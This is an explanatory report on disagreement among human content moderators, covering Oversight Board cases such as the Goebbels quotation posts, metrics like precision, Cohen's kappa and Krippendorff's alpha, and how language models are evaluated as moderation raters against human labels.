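# Disagreement and speed among human content moderators, and how AI models are compared with them

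## How content is reviewed and labelled

Content moderation is the work of deciding whether posts, images, videos and comments break the rules of the service that hosts them, and then acting on the decision. On the largest platforms the volume is enormous. According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, which dates from December 2022, Meta was then making about 100 million enforcement attempts on Facebook and Instagram every day, so that even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. (The Board is an independent body that Meta funds to rule on disputed content decisions.)

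In each of those decisions, a rater, who may be a person or an AI model, compares one item with a policy and labels it a violation or permitted. The policy is the detailed version of the written rules that the company enforces. Trained people often label the same item differently, and the careful review that might settle the disagreement is too slow and expensive for all but a few items. Both problems make it harder to tell whether an AI model labels content as well as people do, a question platforms now face constantly. The history of a single Facebook post shows how these problems begin.

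### One post, from flag to appeal

The Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* (2021) decision describes a post that a Facebook user reshared in October 2020, two years after first posting it, when the site's "memory" feature brought it up again. The post was a quotation, falsely attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, which said that arguments should appeal to emotion and instinct and that truth does not matter. The user added no comment, picture or symbol. Facebook (now Meta) removed the post under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The user had meant to compare the sentiment with Donald Trump's presidency, and the replies suggest that their friends understood this.

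A post can come up for review because a user reports it or because software flags it. Neither happened when the Goebbels post first went up, which is why it stayed up for two years. Meta says its software removes most violating content before anyone reports it and decides some user reports without a person. People review the rest in an order that depends on how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta's accounts of human review date from 2022 to 2024, before the company began moving the work to AI.

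A frontline reviewer works through a queue of posts, some of which take only a glance. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that others, such as possible bullying between people who know each other, go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them on to subject-matter experts. Frontline reviewers can do little more than apply the policy as written or escalate the post. Meta reserves some rules, such as its ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials, for specialised teams because applying them requires outside context. If a post breaks the letter of a rule, only those teams may leave it up because it is newsworthy or because removing it would defeat the rule's purpose.

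Few posts reach reviewers with wider powers to weigh context. The Oversight Board learned that cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review before enforcement, sent these reviewers roughly 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified for enforcement. Posts from accounts on Meta's protected lists always got this review before removal, while ordinary users' posts were much less likely to get it. For the protected accounts, a regional team could clear a post but could not remove it. The first group with power to remove it was a central "Early Response Team", which could call in policy experts, lawyers and public relations staff or, rarely, send the decision to the company's senior leadership.

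An ordinary user can still appeal a removal. According to Meta's *Appealed content*, another reviewer then looks at the post. If that reviewer agrees with the removal, it stands; if not, a third reviewer decides. A wrongly removed post is therefore restored only if both of these reviewers clear it. This process protects fairly well against one reviewer's mistake, but much less against a mistake in the rule, since all three reviewers apply the same rule. Meta also warns that the number of appeals doesn't measure the number of errors, because people appeal for many reasons.

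A user who has exhausted Meta's own process can then appeal only to the Oversight Board. According to Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board*, the user gets a reference number and may submit the case, but the Board chooses which cases it hears. Its rulings bind Meta. In January 2021 the Board overturned the removal of the Goebbels post, and Facebook restored the post.

### Why the frontline has so little discretion

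According to Facebook, no reviewer had made a mistake. Under its internal rules, any quotation attributed to a designated dangerous person counted as support for that person, unless the user made some other intent explicit in the post. Reviewers could consider only the post itself, so they could not take the friends' comments into account. A reviewer who followed these rules had to label the post a violation.

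The Oversight Board objected to the instructions. It said that the public version of the policy did not contain the rule about quotations, and that the quotation did not promote Nazi ideology. It also said that the company had told reviewers to ignore relevant evidence: the replies, the user's location and the election campaign then under way. But the Board conceded that moderation at scale may sometimes require removing posts with too little context.

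In *CoPE* (2025), Chakrabarti and Willner, who build labelling models at the firm Zentropi, and their colleagues give the fullest explanation of why companies write rules like this. Staff with a broad understanding of a platform's priorities can handle edge cases well, but they work so slowly that they can examine only a tiny fraction of decisions. Frontline reviewers, who may number in the thousands on a single platform, make many of the rest. If each used personal judgement, the fate of a post would depend on which reviewer received it. Companies therefore write frontline policies as "black and white codes", which reviewers are to follow with as little judgement of their own as possible. Companies also want consistent decisions because they train software to predict what reviewers would decide, and the software learns poorly from reviewers who decide the same thing in different ways.

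Detailed rules grow long as policy writers try to anticipate each new edge case. Casey Newton's 2019 report for The Verge on Facebook's contractors, as Yang and Crosier Samuel summarise it, described several overlapping sets of guidelines, including a 15,000-word document of "Known Questions", and updates that sometimes arrived late enough to cause errors. Rigid rules can also make reviewers consistently wrong. Every reviewer who applied the quotation rule faithfully would have removed the 2020 post, and their agreement would not have been evidence that the removal was right.

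The Oversight Board's *Goebbels Quote* (2023) decision covers four posts with another line attributed to Goebbels, about a lie becoming the truth after a thousand repetitions. This time every user had added a caption drawing parallels with present-day politics. The policy allowed neutral discussion and condemnation of dangerous figures, so on Meta's own reading these posts were permitted. Meta removed all four anyway, and restored them once the Board asked about them. It admitted that it had misapplied its rule, whereas in the 2020 case it had defended the removal as correct.

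Yang and Crosier Samuel, two students writing up a session of Harvard's AI safety course, describe a class debate over a Goebbels post whose details match the 2023 cases. Some students wanted it removed because it looked like an inspirational quotation, and a reader who did not know the source might take it as an endorsement. Others doubted that the post "praises", "substantially supports" or "represents" the Nazis, as the policy words it. A few preferred an age restriction or a community note instead. Yang and Crosier Samuel report that the class split nearly 50-50 and that the final vote leaned towards leaving the post up.

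This was a seminar, so it is weak evidence of how often professional reviewers disagree. The students had no enforcement manual, and if they saw only the image and the quotation, they lacked the captions that accompanied the posts Meta restored. They also seem to have been considering both whether a post should stay up, which is a question about what the policy ought to be, and whether it breaks the policy as it stands. A label covers only the second, narrower question, and people who agree on that can still disagree on the first.

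### Who the raters are

When a policy's wording doesn't settle a case, someone has to interpret it, and in most companies staff closer to the frontline have less authority to do so. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes this hierarchy as a "Pyramid of Truth". At the top are policy experts, who write the rules and have the final say on what they mean. Next are subject-matter experts, highly trained specialists whose labels Pinterest trusts enough to use as the standard for scoring everyone else. Below them are team leads, experienced reviewers who check the work of the level below. The base consists of large reviewing teams and, in Pinterest's version, AI models.

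Reviewers at lower levels are less trusted but can label more content. Experts are few and their labels are expensive, while reviewers at the base can label at the pace the platform needs. Meta reported in January 2022 that its partner companies employed over 15,000 such reviewers, who worked in more than 50 languages. A policy author can't discuss borderline cases with that many people, so most reviewers know the author's intentions only through the policy's text and must decide for themselves whatever it leaves open.

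Policy authors are trusted most, partly because they read the policy more carefully than new recruits do, but also because they can settle an ambiguity by ruling on it. A frontline reviewer who read an ambiguous sentence differently before the ruling had not clearly made a mistake.

The pyramid ranks reviewers by policy expertise, but a correct label also requires understanding the post. Meta's Early Response Team had more policy expertise and more discretion than the regional teams beneath it. However, the Oversight Board found that it lacked language and regional expertise and relied on those teams for translations and background. When a post's meaning depends on local slang, the people who know the policy best may need others to explain it.

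### Counting right and wrong labels

To score a rater, someone must first fix a reference label for every item, the label that will count as correct. The rest is arithmetic. Suppose a rater reviews 10,000 posts, of which 200 are violations according to the reference labels (the figures are invented):

| | Reference: violation | Reference: permitted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rater: violation** | 160 | 196 | 356 |
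| **Rater: permitted** | 40 | 9,604 | 9,644 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of the rater's "violation" labels that are correct (160 of 356, or 45%). *Recall* is the share of true violations that the rater finds (160 of 200, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted posts that the rater wrongly marks as violations (196 of 9,800, or 2%).

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 97.6% here. A rater who marked every post as permitted would score higher, at 98%, while missing every post that broke the rules.

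A rater who finds 80% of violations and wrongly removes only one permitted post in fifty can still be mistaken in more than half of all removals. This happens when permitted posts outnumber violations 49 to 1, because even a small share of the permitted posts is then a large number. The effect grows as violations become rarer. If only 20 of 10,000 posts are violations, the same rater finds 16 of them and wrongly removes about 200 permitted posts, so precision drops to about 7%. Prevalence can be as low as this 0.2% in practice. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 0.15% to 0.16% for violent and graphic content on Facebook in late 2025.

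The denominator of a published error figure therefore matters. Meta uses the phrase "enforcement precision" for its finding that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Precision in the sense above is a share of removals, not of all content, and the two figures can differ greatly. In the table, wrong removals are about 2% of all posts but 55% of removals. People made hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, so a rate below 0.1% could still mean almost 100 million wrong removals per hundred billion posts.

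The choice of items matters just as much. In early 2022, under one branch of cross-check, Meta's reviewers re-examined posts that the company had initially judged to be violations and cleared 70% to 80% of them. If the second decisions are treated as correct, the initial ones had a precision of only 20% to 30%. But an algorithm had picked those posts partly because the initial decisions seemed likely to be wrong, so the figure does not represent Meta's enforcement as a whole.

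Any errors in the reference labels also affect all of these measures. The 2020 Goebbels removal counts as a correct detection under Facebook's internal rule but as a false positive under the Board's ruling. Changes in labelling can also shift larger statistics. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributed the rise to better reviewer training and workflows, which had changed how people labelled the sample.

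### Model raters

Platforms have used software to moderate content for many years. Older classifiers each learned a fixed category from large numbers of human labels, so changing the policy required new labels and retraining. A language model can instead take the policy as input. OpenAI's blog post *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (15 August 2023) was an early proposal to do this, using what was then the company's leading model.

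Policy experts write a guideline, then pick and label a small number of examples to create a golden set. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the guideline that might have caused the difference, and rewrite the text. The labelling and rewriting continue until the experts are satisfied with the policy. GPT-4's labels can then be used to train a much smaller model that is cheaper to run on large volumes of content.

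OpenAI argued that this would cut the time needed to revise policies from months to hours, make labels more consistent and reduce people's exposure to disturbing material. It also warned that the model might carry biases from its training, and wanted people to keep checking the results and to concentrate on the hard cases.

In this design, when a model and an expert disagree, the experts check the policy text for faults as well as the model. This is sensible, given how much frontline labelling depends on that text. But high agreement at the end of the process is weak evidence of the model's quality, since the experts have been rewriting the policy using those same examples. The approach is already in use on a large scale. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing about half of Meta's content review by June 2026.

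## Measuring how often human raters agree

A platform has to know how consistently people label content before it can judge whether a model labels it as well as they do. To measure this, the platform draws a sample of posts, has at least two raters label every post without seeing each other's labels, and compares the labels before the raters discuss them.

Ordinary moderation records are a poor measure of agreement, because they seldom contain two independent decisions about the same post. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals by volunteer moderators and bots in 24 Reddit communities. About one in seven of these actions belonged to a case in which moderators had contradicted each other, and nearly half of those involved a bot. But the actions covered about 3.7 million comments, so more than four in five comments received only one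 decision, with no second decision to compare it with. When a second moderator did act, it may have been because the first decision looked wrong. The one-in-seven figure therefore doesn't measure how often two moderators would disagree if both labelled every comment.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 posts. Each flags 50 as violations, and 30 of those flags fall on the same posts (the figures are invented):

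| | Rater B: violation | Rater B: permitted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rater A: violation** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Rater A: permitted** | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of posts that both raters labeled the same way. Here it is 96%, because both flagged 30 of the 1,000 posts and neither flagged 930. The figure is high mainly because of the posts that neither rater flagged. When one rater flags a post, the other also flags it only 60% of the time (30 of 50). They agree on 43% of the 70 posts that at least one of them flagged.

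Two people could also reach high raw agreement without reading anything. If each flagged a random 5% of posts, both would flag 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05) and neither would flag 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on 90.5%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the raters got beyond this point, as a share of the distance that remained:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater flags. In the example, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more often than expected by chance.

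*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of label pairs on the same post that differ, which is 0.04 here. Dₑ is the share that would differ if someone drew pairs at random from all 2,000 labels, regardless of the post. Since 100 of those labels are "violation" and 1,900 are "permitted", Dₑ is 2 × 100 × 1,900 / (2,000 × 1,999), or about 0.095. Alpha is therefore also about 0.58.

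The two measures give almost the same result here, but they suit different data. Cohen's kappa is for two raters who have both labelled everything, and it keeps their individual flagging rates separate. Fleiss' kappa pools the rates and allows more raters. Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement* that alpha handles any number of raters and missing labels, and lets the researcher decide how serious each kind of disagreement is. It therefore suits a platform whose reviewers each see a different part of the sample, or one that considers confusing hate speech with bullying a smaller error than confusing it with a permitted joke.

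### Why the violation rate changes the figures

Now suppose the two raters again disagree about 40 of 1,000 posts, but half the posts are violations and each rater flags 500. Raw agreement is still 96%, but the agreement expected by chance is now only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.92. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar pair of cases, in which 85% agreement produces a kappa of 0.70 when the two labels are equally common and 0.32 when one is much more common.

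*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), which describes a project to label posts from Myanmar, gives an extreme example. If a batch of 100 posts contains one hateful post, and one annotator finds it while the other marks every post as permitted, they agree on 99% of the posts but their kappa is 0.

Such low values still contain information. The annotator who marked everything as permitted showed no ability to find hate speech. In the worked example with few violations, each rater flagged 50 items and the other rater disagreed on 20 of them, compared with 20 of 500 in the balanced example. But readers can't tell from a low kappa whether the raters are worse than those in another study.

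To see why, take two raters who are each as good as the one in the earlier table of right and wrong labels: they find 80% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of permitted posts. Suppose they make their mistakes independently. Their agreement then depends on the sample:

| Violations in the sample | Raw agreement | Share of one rater's flags that the other shares | Cohen's kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
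| 50% | 82.0% | 78% | 0.63 |
| 2% | 95.5% | 37% | 0.35 |
| 0.2% | 96.0% | 8% | 0.06 |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, but as violations become rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls. A reader comparing samples would conclude that the raters had improved if they looked at raw agreement, or got worse if they looked at kappa. Adding extra violations to a test sample is a sensible way to save expensive labels, but it usually produces a higher kappa than the same reviewers would reach on ordinary traffic.

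Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, provide a real example. Two of the researchers labelled four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its moderation rules:

| Set of 1,000 posts | Violations in the final labels | Posts on which the two raters disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 31 |
| Unlabelled posts resembling ones that Bluesky had labelled | 34.6% | 120 |
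| Posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful | 83.7% | 163 |
| Posts from verified organisations | 0% | 0 |

The published kappa of 0.813 matches the four sets combined and is a poor guide to agreement on a random post. If the two raters flagged posts about as often as the final labels did, their kappa was only about 0.4 on the random set, about 0.73 on the lookalike posts and about 0.4 on the posts that Bluesky had labelled. The combined kappa is higher than any of these because it also reflects how easily raters can tell the sets apart, such as a news agency's posts from pornography. The sets also differ because the raters discussed their disagreements on the random posts and clarified their rules before they labelled the rest.

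Some researchers prefer statistics that stay high when one label dominates. Gwet's AC1 replaces kappa's chance term with 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "violation" labels, and PABAK fixes it at 0.5. In the first worked example, where kappa is 0.58, AC1 is 0.96 and PABAK is 0.92. But the two people who flag a random 5% of posts without reading them would score about 0.9 on AC1 and 0.81 on PABAK, while their kappa would be 0. Menzner and Leidner point out this weakness and conclude that the statistics measure different things. They advise researchers to choose a main measure in advance and also report raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative measure.

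*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary about harms from AI, follows much of this advice by reporting raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together. Kappa fell to exactly 0 in some subsets because one annotator had given every item the same label. The paper treats the high AC1 values as evidence of strong reliability, which seems too generous for those subsets, because an annotator whose label never varies hasn't shown that they can tell the categories apart. For moderation, the most useful addition is often a plain table of counts, from which readers can work out how often a second rater also flags what the first rater flagged.

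### Agreement in recent studies

The next table lists human agreement figures from recent studies of social media posts. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had crowd workers label posts about the 2024 US election. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, calculated agreement for three existing hate speech datasets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) and *AfriHate* (2025) cover tweets in several languages.

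| Study | Raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Two researchers | Bluesky posts: safe or unsafe | 92% raw; Cohen's kappa 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | 34 crowd workers, three per post | Conspiracy | 83% raw; mean Cohen's kappa 0.43 |
| | | Hate speech | 91% raw; 0.32 |
| | | Sensationalism | 68% raw; 0.23 |
| | | Satire | 92% raw; 0.16 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Annotators working in several languages | Hateful, offensive or neutral | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
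| | | Violent or non-violent hate | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.67 |
| | | Adult content | Mean Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |
| | | Scams | Mean Fleiss' kappa 0.25 |
| Piot and colleagues | Three annotators per post | Hate speech or not, one Spanish dataset | Krippendorff's alpha 0.78 |
| | | Hate speech or not, two English datasets | Krippendorff's alpha 0.51 and 0.50 |
| *AfriHate* | Several annotators per tweet | Hate and abuse in 15 African languages | Randolph's kappa 0.46 to 0.81 |

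The crowd workers' results show how much the choice of statistic matters. They agreed most on satire by raw agreement but least by kappa, because few posts were satire and the workers seldom picked the same ones. Wang and colleagues also report a mean alpha of 0.62, but it covers only the set of workers who agreed most in each category. The average alpha was much lower, at 0.18 for hate speech and 0.11 for satire. Each set covered only 25 posts, so a single disputed post could considerably change the result for a rare category.

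The *AfriHate* range comes from Randolph's kappa, which, like PABAK, assumes a fixed rate of chance agreement, so it is not directly comparable with the other kappas. *AfriHate* attributes some of its highest values to how the tweets were selected. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, for example, the team collected only potentially hateful or abusive tweets.

Many papers interpret such numbers with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) argues that fixed thresholds are too rigid for subjective tasks and rare categories, and notes that kappas for toxic comments typically lie between 0.2 and 0.4. For example, agreement between the two hypothetical raters above would be "substantial" in a balanced sample and "slight" in one with 0.2% violations.

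Many of the raters in the table were researchers or crowd workers, so the results may not hold for trained reviewers at a large platform. The results are still strong evidence that people often disagree when they label the same post for hate speech using the same instructions.

### When the same person labels a post twice

When two raters disagree, each may hold a settled view, or either might have chosen the other label on a different day. A test-retest study distinguishes these possibilities by having raters label the same items again after enough time to forget their first answers.

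*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured how often crowd workers agreed with one another and with their own earlier labels. The workers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen of the 30 people who started completed both rounds. When deciding whether posts were offensive, individuals repeated their own earlier label 74.4% of the time, while pairs of different people agreed 68.3% of the time, a gap of only about six percentage points.

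An earlier study of hate speech labels, also led by Abercrombie, found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%, over a similar interval. The inconsistency in the later study was spread across participants, not caused by a few careless ones. Across all four tasks, the most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent repeated 67.5%.

These figures probably exaggerate how inconsistent raters are on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The sample was also small, and crowd workers may pay less attention than employed reviewers. Still, platforms most need reliable labels for hard posts, and the study suggests that a single decision by one person is a weak reference label for them.

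Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that raters agreed with their own earlier labels less often as more time passed, so a repeat check within the same session may partly measure memory. A search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers found only 56 relevant ones that reported any check of raters' agreement with themselves.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that self-consistency is especially valuable for subjective labels. People can have different favourite ice cream flavours, for example, but each person should give the same answer when asked again. By this reasoning, raters who disagree with each other but are self-consistent have different views, while raters who also contradict themselves are facing an unclear item or working carelessly. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed this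 reading too, but their experiment did not support it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. They agreed poorly with each other (their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task), and their final categories did not explain which items produced inconsistent labels. Retesting is a much less dependable way to find out why people disagree than to measure how stable a label is.

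### Reliability and correctness

The measures so far assess *reliability*, or how well raters match one another or themselves. Measuring *correctness*, or how well raters match the policy, requires reference labels. Tian and colleagues track both at Pinterest, using Cohen's kappa for reliability and a golden set labeled by experts for correctness.

If reliability and correctness are both high, the instructions and training appear to be working, at least for the kinds of posts in the sample. If reliability is high but correctness is low, the raters are making the same mistake. Pinterest treats this as a sign that the raters have misunderstood part of the policy and need retraining on it. The problem can also be in the instructions, as with Facebook's old rule about quotations from Nazi leaders, or in the reference labels.

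When reliability and correctness are both low, the policy may be ambiguous or the training inadequate, and Pinterest reviews both when kappa is low. Low reliability with high correctness is nearly impossible if reliability is measured by raw agreement, because two raters who each judge 95% of posts correctly must agree on at least 90%. Kappa, however, can be low even when both raters are usually right. In the sample with 2% violations, the two hypothetical raters above each judge 97.6% of posts correctly, yet their kappa is 0.35. Their accuracy comes mostly from the permitted posts, so the low kappa is a useful warning to check precision and recall.

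High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that they are correct, but disagreement sets a minimum for how often they are wrong. If a policy has one right answer for each post and two raters disagree about 10% of posts, at least one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%.

Rising agreement does not necessarily mean that raters are getting better at the task. In the Myanmar project, agreement between paired annotators rose from an average of 68.75% to 93% over four rounds. The annotators may have learned to recognise hate speech better, or they may have settled into shared habits.

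One way to investigate is to have a separate group label the same items. Wong and colleagues' method, *cross-replication reliability*, compares each label from one group with each label from the other on the same item. Like alpha, its statistic, κₓ, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but with both calculated only from pairs that contain one rater from each group.

One study compared raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, using four million judgements of facial expressions. For "sadness", raters within Mexico City and within Budapest had kappas of about 0.51 and 0.52, and agreement between the two cities was almost as high, at 0.47. For "contentment", raters in Mexico City reached 0.45 among themselves and those in Kuala Lumpur 0.64, but agreement between the two cities was about zero. Each group was fairly reliable but applied the label to different faces,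 which data from only one city would not have shown.

A platform can use the same method to compare ordinary reviewers with trusted experts. If each group agrees internally but the two groups disagree with each other, the ordinary reviewers have probably learned a different version of the policy. Wong and colleagues add that ordinary reviewers who agree with one another much more than the experts do may be copying from one another or following oversimplified guidelines.

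Disagreement within either group also lowers κₓ, so they divide it by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal kappas. The normalised figure estimates how similar the groups would look without that internal noise, and it can make agreement on individual labels look higher than it is. Piot and colleagues used it to compare human annotators with three small language models that had received no definition of hate speech, and obtained values of 0.36 to 0.41. The models agreed so poorly with one another that these values imply a κₓ of only about 0.12 to 0.15. The lower number matters more to someone who has to rely on an individual label.

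### What platforms have published about errors

Platforms rarely publish error rates for their human reviewers. The best-known figure comes from Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that the company's review teams made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. As a rough guide, two reviewers who each made independent mistakes on 10% of posts would agree on about 82% of them.

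Meta reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% of those on Instagram were correct, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. These figures don't measure the same thing as the one-in-ten error rate from seven years earlier. They combine decisions by people and software, and they cover only removals, so they don't count violations that stayed up.

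Meta also announced that it had halved its enforcement mistakes by the first quarter of 2025. Meta presented this as a good sign, but the trade publication Social Media Today doubted that it necessarily was. The doubt is reasonable, because a company that removes fewer posts will remove fewer by mistake even if its reviewers become no more accurate.

In Pinterest's published results, Tian and colleagues give the scores of panels and AI models only as differences from one non-expert reviewer's score, and they do not publish that score. Readers can therefore see whether a panel or model did better than a single human reviewer, but not how often that reviewer was wrong.

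## Finding out why human raters disagree

A platform whose raters often disagree has to know why before it can choose a remedy. More training may help reviewers who have misunderstood a clear rule, but it won't help much if the rule supports two readings. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) sorted the reasons people label offensive language differently into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, they found subjectivity was the most common. The order may differ on a platform, where a written policy is supposed to replace each reviewer's own sense of what is offensive.

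### Unclear policy wording

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much written instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. Only the instructions differed:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
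| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help. People who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave their personal opinions, which suggests that they too were relying on their own views. Because the instructions were assigned at random, the jump in agreement in the third group is good evidence that detailed guidelines can remove most disagreement. But the experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show whether the ratings were correct.

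Röttger and colleagues distinguish two reasons for collecting labels. Researchers studying what people think is hateful should expect disagreement and keep it, while a platform that wants everyone to apply one policy should treat each disagreement as a problem to fix.

One vague clause can lead reviewers to remove content that an otherwise specific policy was not meant to cover. Dave Willner, a co-author of *CoPE* who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies, gives an example in a talk reproduced in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024). When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed specific things to remove, plus anything else that was "sexually explicit". The reviewers took this clause to include kissing and holding hands, and began removing photos of both. The policy's writers had not realised the clause could be read that way.

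Willner also described a test of twelve full-time Facebook employees who had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Facebook asked them to sort material into "report" and "do not report" without talking to one another, and they agreed only about 40% of the time.

The figure is hard to interpret. If there were only two options, it can't be the average agreement between two employees, because even a six-to-six split on every item would have left 30 of the 66 possible pairs, or 45%, in agreement. Willner may have meant that all twelve agreed on 40% of the items. That would be consistent with much higher agreement between any two employees. If each employee independently departed from the usual answer on about 7% of items, all twelve would agree about 40% of the time and any two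 about 86% of the time. Willner was recalling the test years later, and he did not say how many items it included or why the employees disagreed. His account is still useful evidence that experience and a serious subject don't guarantee consensus in a group.

### Slips and fatigue

Some disagreements disappear when a rater looks again, and *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) measured how many. Three annotators answered a series of questions about what toxic Reddit comments implied. For 47 English comments, they then reviewed their answers alongside their colleagues', corrected their own mistakes and classified the disagreements.

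Mistakes affected between 2% and 21% of the comments, depending on the question. They were most common when the annotators had to say whether a comment implied something negative, positive or neutral. All three had originally agreed on 55% of comments, and mistakes explained the disagreement on another 21%, nearly half of the remainder. When asked whether the implication concerned the past, present or future, the annotators had agreed on only 34% of comments, but mistakes explained the disagreement on just 4%.

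In many other cases the annotators decided that their different answers were all correct. For example, one had read a comment as criticising President Erdoğan and another as criticising his government. The same can happen when reviewers have to name the rule that a post breaks, because a post may break two, but not when they only choose between "violation" and "permitted".

The true share of slips in moderation could be quite different. Schouten and colleagues examined only comments that all three annotators had already judged to have a toxic implication, so they left out the disagreements most like a moderation decision. The annotators could also see their colleagues' answers when they decided whether they had made a mistake, which may have made them too willing to say they had. The 47 comments are also a small sample.

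Professional reviewers' working conditions probably cause more slips. According to Willner, reviewers read the rules once, then rely on a rough idea of them until a manager corrects them. When the rules change, their decisions lag behind. A reviewer may make a thousand decisions a day, mostly about dull material that breaks no rule, and Willner compared the work to watching static on a television in case something appears.

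Willner was arguing that AI should take over much of this work, and he gave no error rates. A platform can check his account by adding posts that already have reference labels to reviewers' queues. If errors rise towards the end of a shift, fatigue is a likely cause, and shorter sessions may help. If they rise just after a policy update, reviewers are probably still applying the old rule from memory.

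### Missing context

Reviewers who agree on what a rule means can still disagree about what a post means. In *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, a fuller transcript of the same talk, Willner (2024) gave the example of one person calling another an elephant. The word could mean that the person is old, wrinkled, fat, wise or a Republican, and only people who know their relationship can tell which. Other decisions depend on general knowledge. Facebook could easily agree to allow photographs that had won a Pulitzer Prize, but reviewers could apply that exception only if they recognised the photographs.

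Reviewers who lack context have to guess it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which covers the labelling of toxic comments, points out that people guess differently, and treats this as partly a fault in the instructions. The instructions could have supplied the context or said what to do without it. For example, a policy could tell reviewers to permit an insult when they can't tell whether it is a joke between friends. Reviewers would then agree more often, although they still wouldn't know what the post meant.

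Disputes between Reddit moderators show a similar pattern. Alipour and colleagues compared the reasons moderators and bots recorded for disputed and undisputed decisions. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which members of one community act together to disrupt another, were also more common among disputed cases, while formatting violations and spam were more common among undisputed ones. Moderators can see a formatting violation in the comment itself, but they have to judge the writer's intent to recognise trolling.

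Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments have recorded reasons, and the 24 communities were mostly political or controversial ones that had chosen to publish their logs. The pattern may therefore be weaker or stronger elsewhere on Reddit.

Many of the disputes began with an action by a bot, which was even less able to use context than a hurried person. One bot removed a comment in which a European joked about their own body fat, because its racism filter contained the word "europoor". In the disputed cases, the first action was a removal 95% of the time when a bot acted first, compared with 31% when a person did.

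The paper gives two figures for how many disputes were between people, and they are difficult to reconcile. It reports that 87% of the disputed sequences started with a bot and ended with a person, while fewer than 8% started and ended with a person. It also reports that cases involving only people accounted for 54% of all actions in disputed cases. Both could be true only if the average human-only case contained at least 14 times as many actions as the average case involving a bot, which seems unlikely. By either figure, a large part of the recorded disagreement is between people and crude software, and better filters would reduce that part more than better training for moderators would.

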